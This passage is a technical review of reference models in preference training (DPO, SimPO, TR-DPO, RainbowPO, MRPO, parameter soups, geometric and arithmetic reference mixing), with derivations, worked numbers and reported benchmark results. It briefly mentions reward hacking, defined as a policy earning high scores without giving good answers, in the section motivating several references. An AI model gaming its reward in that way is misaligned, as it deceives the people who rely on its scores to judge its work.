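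The Mistral model did become long-winded when they trained it with this loss. Its answers were about twice as long as those of the best DPO model, and it scored 12.84 against 16.25, although it ranked more pairs correctly (69.7% against 60.5%). They also tried using the starting model as the reference but without the prompt in its input. This version scored 13.63, and its answers were only 8% longer than under DPO. Even without the prompt, the reference mostly kept the length under control, which suggests that much of a reference's practical value comes from representing what ordinary text looks like.

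Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, dropped the reference but dealt with length directly. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [average log π per token of the chosen response − average log π per token of the rejected response] − γ)

where γ is a fixed positive margin. They recommend β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 150 tokens averaging −0.9. The totals are −160 and −135, so the policy margin is −25, although the typical token of the chosen response is the more probable. SimPO uses the difference in averages, +0.1. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the pair's weight is σ(0.8), or 0.690, and it stays above 0.5 until the difference reaches γ/β, or 0.5 nats per token.

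Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because it is close to the quantity that guides generation. In their experiments, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs after DPO. SimPO trains on that average directly. Without γ, its loss is the same as that of length-normalised DPO with a reference that gives every token in the vocabulary equal probability. Under that reference, every response has the same average log-probability, so the reference terms cancel. Like the reference in DPO, the margin γ sets how far the policy should favour the chosen response over the rejected one, but it sets the same target for every pair.

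SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, across four starting models. The largest gain was with a Mistral base model, which scored 15.1 with DPO and 21.5 with SimPO. Without length normalisation, the SimPO version scored 11.9 and produced long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead gave a score of 16.8. SimPO's success therefore depends heavily on length normalisation, and the experiments do not show that dropping the reference was itself an advantage. DPO's reference also partly corrects for length. The rank correlation between response length and average log-probability was 0.82 with neither a reference nor normalisation, 0.59 with DPO and 0.34 with SimPO.

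Nothing in the SimPO loss keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues still measured a fairly small KL divergence, which they attribute to a low learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models. They concede that a SimPO policy could in principle reach a low loss while degenerating. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) goes further and says that training with SimPO until convergence is never feasible. In effect, SimPO keeps the reference as a starting point and relies on small steps and early stopping to stay near it.

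Meng and colleagues report that SimPO takes about 20% less time and 10% less memory than a standard DPO implementation, though the memory advantage disappears if DPO runs the reference separately.

### Updating the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep the reference but let it follow the policy. Their method is TR-DPO, short for trust-region DPO, and it has two versions. A hard update copies the policy's parameters into the reference every τ training steps. A soft update changes the reference after every step:

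new reference parameters = c × policy parameters + (1 − c) × old reference parameters

where c is between 0 and 1.

Immediately after a hard update, the policy and reference margins are equal, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight of the example pair, whose policy margin is −2, rises from 0.310 back to 0.5, and training on it resumes. The weight of a pair on which the policy was 20 nats ahead of the reference also rises, from 0.119 to 0.5, whether or not the pair needs more training. The reference still limits movement between updates, but it no longer limits the total distance from the starting model.

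Soft updates can remove even more of the restraint. Gorbatovski and colleagues often used c = 0.6, which cuts the original model's share of the reference to about 0.01% after ten steps. The reference then trails the policy by only a step or two, so the weights should stay close to 0.5 throughout. That is nearly the equal weighting that made models degenerate in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, yet TR-DPO often improved results.

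Their explanation concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes. The curvature with respect to z is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at the start of training and 0.105 once the weight w has fallen to 0.119. They suggest that if chosen responses begin to lose probability, a flat loss makes this hard to reverse, and that updating the reference restores the curvature. In a toy problem, DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those responses. This fits the hypothesis but does not isolate curvature as the cause.

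Results on real tasks varied. On Reddit summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 as the judge, hard-update TR-DPO beat DPO by 49.4% to 41.0%, but the soft-update version lost to DPO by 40.0% to 47.8%. With a Llama 3 base model, hard-update TR-DPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of 27.7, compared with 18.2 for DPO, although the DPO figure came from Meng and colleagues rather than a new run.

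Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied β for a 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts. When the trained models had moved far from the starting model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO answers higher than DPO answers at the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that updating the reference does more than lowering β does.

### Mixing the reference with a fixed margin

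Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025), in *RainbowPO*, noticed that SimPO's fixed margin can itself be seen as a reference. Imagine a policy π_γ whose average log-probability per token is always γ/β higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Length-normalised DPO with π_γ as its reference is exactly SimPO. Zhao and colleagues mix this imaginary policy with the SFT model:

mixed reference ∝ π_ref^α × π_γ^(1−α)

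This is a weighted geometric mean, an operation that can also combine two real models. Write m for the policy's difference in average log-probability per token between the two responses, and m_ref for the SFT model's. The loss is then

−log σ(β × m − αβ × m_ref − (1 − α) × γ)

Setting α = 1 gives length-normalised DPO, and α = 0 gives SimPO. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes another method, α-DPO, that also ranges from SimPO to DPO.

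Suppose both responses in the example pair have 100 tokens, so m_ref is −0.1 and m is −0.02. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.460 at α = 1, 0.608 at α = 0.5 and 0.739 at α = 0. The mixture keeps some information about which pairs are difficult for the SFT model, but gives it less influence.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on a Llama 3 instruction-tuned model, using GPT-4 and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 as judges. Mixing added 0.04 points to ordinary DPO and 1.59 points to length-normalised DPO, averaged over both judges and over scores with and without length adjustment. The full RainbowPO method also adjusts the learning-rate schedule and scales each pair by a measure of uncertainty. With GPT-4 as the judge, it scored 51.66, against 43.65 for tuned DPO and 48.40 for tuned SimPO. When they removed mixing from the full method, the score from GPT-4 fell to 50.52, but the score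 from the Llama judge rose from 63.94 to 64.64. Mixing therefore seems to contribute little, and its effect is uncertain.

The same experiments also provide some support for keeping the reference. After one pass through the data, DPO scored 37.95, SimPO 47.96 and RainbowPO 48.08. After three passes, DPO had gained 5.7 points and RainbowPO 3.6, but SimPO only 0.4. A reference may therefore help models keep improving with longer training, although Zhao and colleagues also adjusted the settings for the longer DPO and SimPO runs.

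### Comparisons with equal tuning

These methods have more settings than DPO, and a poorly tuned baseline can make any of them look good. Yuan and colleagues reran several with a small search over two learning rates and two values of β. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 scores.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | TR-DPO | RainbowPO | Hybrid-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 28.4 | 32.8 |
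| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1 | 38.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3 | 30.7 | 31.8 | 30.3 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.5 |

Every alternative beat DPO in every row, though Hybrid-DPO had the advantage of an extra round of training because its reference was trained with SimPO. The DPO baseline scored 22.6 in the first row but 15.1 in Meng and colleagues' experiments, which used the same base model and training datasets. This 7.5-point difference is larger than SimPO's lead over DPO in either paper.

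A broader search in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) found instead that, after tuning, the alternatives performed about as well as DPO or worse. The search covered at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method, and every policy started from an SFT model. The most important difference between methods was whether the loss compares the two responses with each other, as in DPO, SimPO and ORPO, or scores each one separately. The comparison does not include RainbowPO or TR-DPO, although several of the researchers had worked on TR-DPO.

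Li's finding that SimPO was 11.5 points worse than DPO on grade-school maths is weaker evidence for the reference than it looks. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β at least 20 times higher. At Li's settings, the chosen response's average log-probability would have to exceed the rejected response's by 5 nats per token before the pair's weight fell to 0.5, so nearly every pair would keep a weight of about 0.62. The large deficit also didn't extend to harder maths problems, where the same SimPO model was within half a point of the best method.

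Fair tuning takes a lot of compute because it has to be repeated for each model and dataset. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which used about 11,800 GPU-hours of training and evaluation, found that good DPO settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets. A developer who has only tried DPO at β = 0.1 should probably tune β and try length normalisation before concluding that the reference is the problem.

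### Using a stronger reference

The remaining option is to keep the penalty but use a better reference model. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried this with the same Mistral and Tulu 2 models. They used two stronger references, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B that scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B that scored 34.40. The table gives the best score across the values of β they tried.

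| Reference | Score when training Mistral 7B | Score when training Tulu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own starting copy | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did better with another model as the reference than with a copy of itself only when that other model came from its own family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2). This result is the basis for the similarity condition mentioned earlier. The model and its reference can use different tokenisers, as Tulu 2 and Llama 3 do.

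The best β was 1.0 with a well-matched reference, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was a copy of the starting model. A strong penalty limits improvement when it keeps the policy close to a weak model, but can help when it pulls the policy towards a better one. The Mistral policy's final score was 20.25, just below its reference's 20.55, so much of its gain may have come from imitating the reference. The Tulu 2 policy gained only 0.71 points from a far stronger reference.

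The evidence for the similarity condition is limited because it comes from only two trained models and two references. Liu, Liu and Cohan had no direct measure of similarity. They suggest the KL divergence between the models as a measure, but say it is hard to estimate because there are so many possible responses. For now, a developer with several candidate references has to train with each one to find out which is compatible.

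## The case for several references

A developer can use several candidate references in the same training run instead of choosing one. Le, Tran and colleagues (2024) proposed this method, which they call MRPO, in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. They describe it as the first of its kind for direct preference training.

### What several models could add

Developers train open models on different data, so the models do well on different inputs. Le and colleagues argue that a policy held near several of them can learn from each. They also expect several constraints to regularise the policy more strongly than one, which should reduce overfitting and reward hacking. In reward hacking, a policy earns high scores without giving good answers.

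Each extra reference adds little more than a scoring pass before training, and the resulting policy takes no more compute to run than one trained with DPO. A developer could therefore use a large reference to help train a model small enough for a phone. Le and colleagues tried this with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter second reference, but the gain over DPO was only 0.2 points.

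Le and colleagues name three difficulties with using several references. An objective with several KL penalties has no obvious closed-form solution like the one behind DPO. Models with different architectures and training data can also give the same response very different probabilities, which can destabilise training. Finally, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each reference. Le and colleagues set these weights by how sharply each reference separates the two responses.

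### The objective and the harmonic rule

With K references π₁ to π_K, the quantity to maximise for each prompt is

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β × [α₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + α_K KL(π ‖ π_K)]

The reference weights α are non-negative and sum to one, and π₁ is the model the policy starts from. With K = 1, this is the ordinary RLHF objective.

The derivation begins as it did for DPO. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average, over the policy's responses, of

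α₁ log[π(y | x) / π₁(y | x)] + … + α_K log[π(y | x) / π_K(y | x)] − r(x, y)/β

DPO's derivation had a single logarithm at this point. To get back to one, Le and colleagues use Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, a weighted average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the weighted average. For example, the ratios 1 and 9 have logarithms that average 1.10, while the logarithm of their average, 5, is 1.61. Le and colleagues replace the sum of logarithms with the larger quantity

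log[α₁ π(y | x)/π₁(y | x) + … + α_K π(y | x)/π_K(y | x)]

The policy's probability is a common factor of every term, so this equals log[π(y | x) / π̃(y | x)], where

π̃(y | x) = 1 / [α₁/π₁(y | x) + … + α_K/π_K(y | x)]

This is the weighted harmonic mean of the references' probabilities, and Le and colleagues call π̃ a virtual reference policy. The problem now has the same form as with one reference, so the remaining steps are the same. The optimal policy is π̃(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), and the training loss is the DPO loss with π̃ in place of π_ref.

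The example below adds a second reference to the three responses used earlier, with equal weights and β = 1.

| Response | First reference | Second reference | Harmonic mean | Reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.52 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 | | 1.00 |

The harmonic means add up to 0.77, so the virtual reference is not a probability distribution. Le and colleagues point out that it need not be one. Dividing every entry by 0.77 would raise each log-probability by the same 0.27 nats. This would not change the reference margin, which is the only part of the reference that the DPO loss uses. In the formula for the optimal policy, Z(x) rescales the probabilities.

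More seriously, applying Jensen's inequality makes the penalty at least as large as before, so the new objective is a lower bound on the original, and the policy that maximises it may not maximise the original. The two objectives are equal when the references agree. If two equally weighted references differ by 30 nats on a response, the new penalty on that response is about 14 nats too large, or 1.4 units of reward at β = 0.1. If they differ by 300 nats, it is about 15 units of reward too large.

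Later work avoids the bound. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) solves the original objective exactly. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) also proves that when a policy is penalised for moving away from both its initial and its current version, the two penalties amount exactly to one penalty, relative to a reference that interpolates between those versions in log-probability.

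The harmonic rule also suits Le and colleagues' aim of stronger regularisation better than their aim of learning from models with different strengths. In the table, C's harmonic mean is much closer to 0.10 than to 0.50. The effect is extreme for whole responses, where log-probabilities of −120 and −150 combine to −149.3. Wu and Echarghaoui describe the rule as a soft minimum for this reason. A response is likely under the virtual reference only if every reference with appreciable weight gives it a fairly high probability. A good response that only one of the models would write therefore gets a low virtual probability.

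### Clipping references that disagree

A soft minimum can let the reference least like the policy take over, and models from different families can differ by hundreds of nats on the same response. Le and colleagues therefore limit how far each additional reference can depart from the starting model π₁. They call this clipped trust-region optimisation. For each response, they replace log π_k with

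min(max(log π_k, (1 + ε) × log π₁), (1 − ε) × log π₁)

Log-probabilities are negative, so (1 + ε) × log π₁ is the lower limit. If the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −120 and ε is 0.05, the limits are −126 and −114, and any other reference's score outside them is replaced by the nearer limit.

The value of ε differs between the two responses in a pair. Let S be the absolute value of the sum of all the references' log-probabilities for a response. Then

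ε = ε_max × S / [S(chosen) + S(rejected)]

where the developer sets ε_max. Le and colleagues reason that a high log-probability is a sign of reliability, so the virtual reference should stay closer to the starting model on such a response. Since longer responses have lower log-probabilities, the longer response in a pair will usually get the wider range. The two values of ε add up to ε_max, so each is typically about half of it.

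The next table shows the formula's results for the two models from the earlier example, in which a policy does not start at its reference. The weights are equal and ε_max = 0.1.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −120 | −124 | +4 |
| Other reference | −150 | −134 | −16 |
| Other reference after clipping | −126.1 | −130.1 | +3.9 |
| Virtual reference without clipping | −149.3 | −133.3 | −16.0 |
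| Virtual reference with clipping | −125.4 | −129.4 | +3.9 |

The other reference almost completely determines the virtual margin without clipping, but has almost no influence once its scores are clipped. Both scores were below the permitted range, so clipping moved them to limits that depend mainly on the starting model, and the reference's strong preference for the rejected response disappeared. More of a reference's preference survives when at least one of its scores is within range. But a typical range of 5% either way is small compared with gaps of hundreds of nats, so many pairs probably resemble this one when the references come from different families. The clipping that makes MRPO trainable may therefore remove much of what the second model was meant to add.

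Le and colleagues tested the clipping on S3, a maths dataset with 2,178 training pairs and 242 test pairs. The policy started as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The second reference was either a version of Llama fine-tuned on other data or a Mistral model. The table gives the share of test pairs on which the chosen response had the higher implicit reward, averaged over five runs.

| ε_max | Second reference from the same family | Second reference from a different family |
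|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as DPO) | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 1,000,000 (no clipping) | 0.51 | 0.45 |

With the Mistral reference and ε_max of 1 or more, the training loss sometimes rose to 10 and occasionally to infinity. The loss formula shows how this can happen. At β = 0.1, the value used in these runs, a pair has a loss of 10 when the virtual reference's margin is 100 nats above the policy's. Such a pair has a weight of almost 1 until the policy has closed most of that gap. A pair with a gap of 100 nats in the other direction has a weight close to zero from the start. Training then concentrates on pairs that the two models score very differently, often because of formatting or tokenisation, and pushes the policy a long way towards a margin that there is no reason to match. With the second Llama model, training stayed stable even without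 clipping.

Le and colleagues conclude that diverse references are more useful than similar ones if clipping keeps training stable. The evidence for this is thin. Accuracy on S3 varied by about five points between runs, nearly as much as the gain from 0.54 to 0.61. MRPO's implicit reward includes the virtual reference's scores, so the accuracy of 0.45 without clipping may partly reflect extreme values of those scores rather than a worse policy.

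They also report that the adaptive ε, with ε_max = 0.1, did better than a fixed ε of 0.1. But the adaptive version allows only about half the range on average, so tighter clipping could explain the improvement.

Wu and Echarghaoui had similar trouble with seven references. On UltraFeedback, MRPO with Le and colleagues' weights produced invalid gradients within five batches, and lower learning rates and limits on gradient size did not help. The loss they write out does not clip the references' log-probabilities, and clipping them might have prevented the failure. They blame the soft minimum, which they consider highly sensitive to small changes in the references' scores. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because changing every score by at most 1 nat can change a soft minimum by at most 1 nat. Multi-DPO, which adds up separate DPO losses and has no soft minimum, also failed on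 the same data, and Le and colleagues found that it would not converge without clipping. The common cause may be that the references disagree too much.

### Averaging the models' parameters

Another way to pool models is to merge them into one reference before training. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model twice on the same data, with different random seeds, and averaged the two sets of parameters:

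merged parameters = ½ × first model's parameters + ½ × second model's parameters

Researchers call such an average a model soup. It is an ordinary language model with proper probabilities, so it needs no combining rule. SALSA started the policy from the first fine-tuned model and trained it with PPO, measuring the KL penalty against the soup. GPT-4 Turbo compared this policy's answers with those of a policy trained with standard PPO. The table gives SALSA's win rates, with ties counted as half a win.

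| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5% | 54.0% | 50.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 57.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |

SALSA came out ahead in all nine comparisons, but the differences are small and most answers tied. With Llama 2 on Arena-Hard, it won 102 times, lost 62 times and tied 335 times. Ordinary PPO was also a weak baseline, since it beat the fine-tuned Llama 2 model only 50.6% of the time on that benchmark.

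Chegini and colleagues used a much weaker penalty for SALSA (β = 0.01) than for PPO (β = 0.2), which produced gibberish at 0.01. They argue that SALSA's soup lies in a wider region of good models, so the policy can move further without harm. Before any reinforcement learning, the soup already earned a higher average reward than either of its components. Some of SALSA's advantage may therefore come from having a better reference of the same family, which also helped Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model. With a strong penalty, the policy's responses shrank towards zero length, because an empty response has no divergence from the soup.

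When Chegini and colleagues replaced the soup with the second fine-tuned model as the sole reference, the win rate against PPO fell to 43.1%, so the averaging itself seems to matter. They also kept the two models separate and averaged their KL penalties, which is Le and colleagues' objective with two equally weighted references. This did not beat PPO, with win rates of 48.4% and 47.2% on their two benchmarks. Le and colleagues also had poor results when they optimised their objective directly with PPO, which they attribute to the instability of reinforcement learning. MRPO's better results are therefore evidence for the harmonic loss with clipping, but little evidence for the objective from which it was derived.

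Parameter averaging requires models that share an architecture. In practice they should also come from the same pretrained model, because fine-tuned versions of one model often lie in the same low-error region, where an average of their parameters still works. A Llama and a Mistral model do not meet this condition. A soup therefore cannot pool knowledge from different developers' models, and pooling that knowledge was Le and colleagues' main reason for using several references. The harmonic rule needs only the probability each model gives a response.

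Chegini and colleagues left DPO to future work, and Fu and Xue (2026) have since applied parameter averaging to iterative DPO in *TPMM-DPO*. In iterative DPO, developers collect new preference pairs from the policy after each round and use the latest policy as the next reference. Fu and Xue instead form the next reference by averaging the parameters of all the policies so far, with weights learned from the preference pairs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for three rounds and deliberately reversed 10% of the labels. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge.

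| Reference for the next round | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest policy | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Simple average of all policies | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Average with learned weights | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Averaging prevented the decline in the third round. It also helped when no labels were reversed, with a final win rate of 70.8% for learned weights and 63.9% for ordinary iterative DPO, so it does more than limit the damage from bad labels. However, the averaged models were all stages of a single training run, so the result supports using a smoother reference but provides little evidence about whether models with different knowledge can complement one another.

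### References with different strengths

Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case of complementary references in *Learning When to Think*. They wanted a vision-language model to answer easy questions directly and reason at length only on hard ones. Their two references were versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, a fast one that answers briefly and a slow one that writes out its reasoning. Each gives very low probability to the other's typical responses.

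Their method, DR-BOLT, combines the two with an arithmetic mean:

mixed reference = ½ × fast model's probability + ½ × slow model's probability

The mixed reference gives a response typical of either model about half the probability that model gives it, whereas the harmonic rule would make such responses very unlikely. DR-BOLT samples responses from both models and scores them for correctness, format and brevity. It then trains the policy to imitate them, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its score, and uses no preference pairs. Lin and colleagues also trained a version of DPO with the same mixed reference on pairs built from the same responses. The table gives scores and average answer lengths on MathVision, a set of visual maths problems, and the share of slow answers across three benchmarks.

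| Method and reference | Slow answers | MathVision score | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted imitation, fast model only | 1.9% | 0.301 | 475 |
| Weighted imitation, slow model only | 97.4% | 0.439 | 5,902 |
| DR-BOLT, both models | 24.1% | 0.606 | 1,058 |
| DPO, both models | 29.4% | 0.568 | 1,398 |

With one reference, the policy nearly always answered in that reference's style, even though it was trained on responses from both models. With two, it used both styles and scored higher than either single-reference version. This is good evidence that a second reference can help when it represents a kind of response that the first would suppress. It is weaker evidence for using several references in DPO, because Lin and colleagues did not train a single-reference DPO model on the same pairs.

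The balance between the two styles also seems delicate. Of the sampled responses, 70% were fast, and DR-BOLT corrects for this so that each model counts equally. Without the correction, the share of slow answers fell from 24.1% to 0.13% and the MathVision score fell to 0.260. The share of slow answers should have fallen by a factor of at most 2.3 under the paper's formula for the ideal policy.

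## The case for deriving the combining rule from the objective

Le and colleagues arrived at the harmonic rule by replacing their objective with a lower bound, because they saw no obvious closed-form solution. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (later retitled *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*) that the objective has an exact solution. If they are right, a developer's choice of objective also determines the combining rule. A reverse KL penalty leads to the geometric mean of the references, and a forward KL penalty leads to the arithmetic mean.

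### Reverse KL and the geometric mean

The objective penalises the weighted sum α₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + α_K KL(π ‖ π_K). Each of these divergences is an average over the policy's responses, so it is enough to look at one response. Because the weights sum to one,

α₁ log[π/π₁] + … + α_K log[π/π_K] = log π − (α₁ log π₁ + … + α_K log π_K)

The expression in brackets is the logarithm of π₁^α₁ × … × π_K^α_K, the weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. Let F(x) be the sum of these means over all possible responses. Dividing each mean by F(x) gives a proper distribution, π_geo, and the bracket becomes log π_geo + log F(x). Averaging over the policy's responses then gives

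α₁ KL(π ‖ π₁) + … + α_K KL(π ‖ π_K) = KL(π ‖ π_geo) − log F(x)

F(x) depends on the references and their weights but not on the policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is optimal. Training with several references and reverse KL penalties is therefore equivalent to training with the single reference π_geo. The rest of the DPO derivation is unchanged, and the optimal policy is π_geo(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

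F(x) cancels in the DPO loss, just as Z(x) did. The reference margin is the weighted average of the separate reference margins. A developer with stored scores can average them and run existing DPO code.

The table applies the rule to the three responses and two references used earlier, with equal weights and β = 1.

| Response | First reference | Second reference | Geometric reference | Reward | Optimal probability |
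|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 2 | 0.59 |

F(x) is 0.87 here, so even a policy identical to π_geo has a penalty of 0.14, entirely because the references disagree. The harmonic rule gave C a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.59. Its policy comes within 1% of the objective's best possible value, so using the bound loses very little when references disagree this mildly. The loss can be much larger for whole responses, on which models can differ by tens of nats.

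The identity also explains some methods that were not designed around it. RainbowPO's mixture of the SFT model with an imaginary fixed-margin policy is a geometric reference, so using it is equivalent to penalising departures from both. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* applies the same algebra to the initial and current versions of a policy and turns the result into a weighted form of supervised fine-tuning. Its method had an average win rate of 92.4%, compared with 85.2% for GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. But both references were stages of one model, so these win rates provide little evidence about pooling models from different developers.

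Chegini and colleagues averaged two KL penalties in PPO, which by the same identity is equivalent to using a geometric reference. Their policy did not beat ordinary PPO, and a loose bound cannot explain this because they optimised the exact objective.

### Forward KL and the arithmetic mean

Forward KL reverses the roles of the two distributions. The penalty becomes α₁ KL(π₁ ‖ π) + … + α_K KL(π_K ‖ π), and each average is over the responses of a reference. The policy enters each divergence only through −log π, weighted by that reference's probabilities. Adding the terms up therefore weights −log π by

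π_arith = α₁ π₁ + … + α_K π_K

This is the arithmetic mean, which is already a proper distribution. The whole penalty equals KL(π_arith ‖ π) plus a constant that measures how far the references are from their mean, so several references again reduce to one.

The optimal policy has a different form from DPO's. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives

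π_opt(y | x) = β × π_arith(y | x) / (Z̃(x) − r(x, y))

Here Z̃(x) is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the three-response example, π_arith is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, Z̃ is 2.47, and the optimal probabilities are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.63.

Solving for the reward gives r = Z̃ − β × π_arith/π_opt, and Z̃ cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The loss for a preference pair is then

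−log σ(β × π_arith(rejected)/π(rejected) − β × π_arith(chosen)/π(chosen))

This loss uses such ratios directly, while ordinary DPO uses their logarithms. The difference is large for whole responses. In the first worked example, training raised the chosen response by 1 nat and lowered the rejected one by 9 nats at β = 0.1. The argument of σ is 1 under DPO and about 810 under the forward-KL loss. At 810, the pair's loss is effectively zero, so the pair stops contributing to training. If the chosen response had instead lost 9 nats and the rejected one had gained 1, the forward-KL loss would be about 810. References that differ from the starting policy by tens of nats would produce far larger values before training began.

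The reference also gains an influence it doesn't have in DPO, where it sets a pair's weight but not the direction of the update. A training step on the forward-KL loss moves the parameters in proportion to

[π_arith(chosen)/π(chosen)] × gradient of log π(chosen) − [π_arith(rejected)/π(rejected)] × gradient of log π(rejected)

Each response now has its own factor, so changing the references can change the direction.

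This loss does not prevent likelihood displacement, even though forward KL penalises a policy for assigning low probability to responses that the references often produce. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, both ratios grow by the same factor, and so does the difference between them. Once the policy margin exceeds the reference margin, lowering both probabilities together therefore reduces this loss, whereas it leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

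### Which responses each reference permits

The support of a distribution is the set of responses with nonzero probability. A geometric mean is zero whenever any factor is zero, so the support of π_geo contains only the responses that are in every reference's support. The arithmetic mean's support contains any response that is in at least one reference's support. Aminian and colleagues describe these two sets as the intersection and the union of the references' supports.

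Language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the difference is one of degree. The better rule depends on how the models' strengths and mistakes overlap. Suppose two models each answer a question correctly half the time. Each has a typical mistake that it makes with probability 0.49 and the other makes with probability 0.01. In a second case, only one model is likely to answer correctly. The table gives the probability of the correct answer when the two models are weighted equally.

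| Case | First model | Second model | Geometric reference | Arithmetic reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer but make different mistakes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Only the first model knows the answer | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

The geometric rule removes both mistakes and knowledge that the models don't share, so it suits developers who want several models to check one another. The arithmetic rule is better for Le and colleagues' other aim, learning from models with different strengths.

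A developer with that aim can avoid the forward-KL loss by using the arithmetic mixture, which is a proper policy, as the single reference in an ordinary reverse KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_arith). Lin and colleagues combined their fast and slow models in this way for their DPO runs. This penalty is not a weighted sum of separate divergences, so the exact solution does not rule it out. The derivation determines the combining rule only if the developer has already decided to add up a separate penalty for each reference.

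### Other divergences

Aminian and colleagues leave more general divergences to future work, but one case takes only a line of algebra. The chi-squared penalty in Huang and colleagues' χPO is, apart from a constant, half the sum of π²/π_ref over all responses. With several references, each response contributes

½ π² × (α₁/π₁ + … + α_K/π_K) = ½ π² / π̃

where π̃ is the harmonic mean. The harmonic rule, which is only a bound under reverse KL, is therefore exact under a chi-squared penalty. The table sets out all three cases. Its last column gives the implicit reward, leaving out terms that are the same for every response to a prompt.

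| Penalty added up over the references | Virtual reference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | Geometric mean | β log(π/π_geo) |
| Forward KL | Arithmetic mean | −β π_arith/π |
| Chi-squared | Harmonic mean | β π/π̃ |

MRPO doesn't match any of the rows because it puts the harmonic mean inside the logarithm that comes from reverse KL. A version of χPO with several references would need two virtual references, the harmonic mean for its ratio term and the geometric mean for its logarithm.

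Choosing a combining rule thus means choosing a penalty, and the penalties protect against different failures. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the optimal policy under forward KL never cuts a response below one eleventh of its reference probability, while under reverse KL it can cut one by a factor of about 22,000. Forward KL is much worse at limiting increases. If a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0, the optimal policy gives the rare response a probability of 2% under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. The references almost never produce that response, so its increase contributes almost nothing to an average over their responses. If the reward of 1 were a mistake, forward KL would offer almost no protection. This is a serious weakness when the rewards come from a finite set of noisy comparisons.

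Aminian and colleagues also hope that several references will make a policy's responses more diverse. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL Regularized RL is designed to mode collapse* that when a model loses diversity in reinforcement learning, the optimiser is often working properly, because a narrow policy is the correct solution to the penalised objective.

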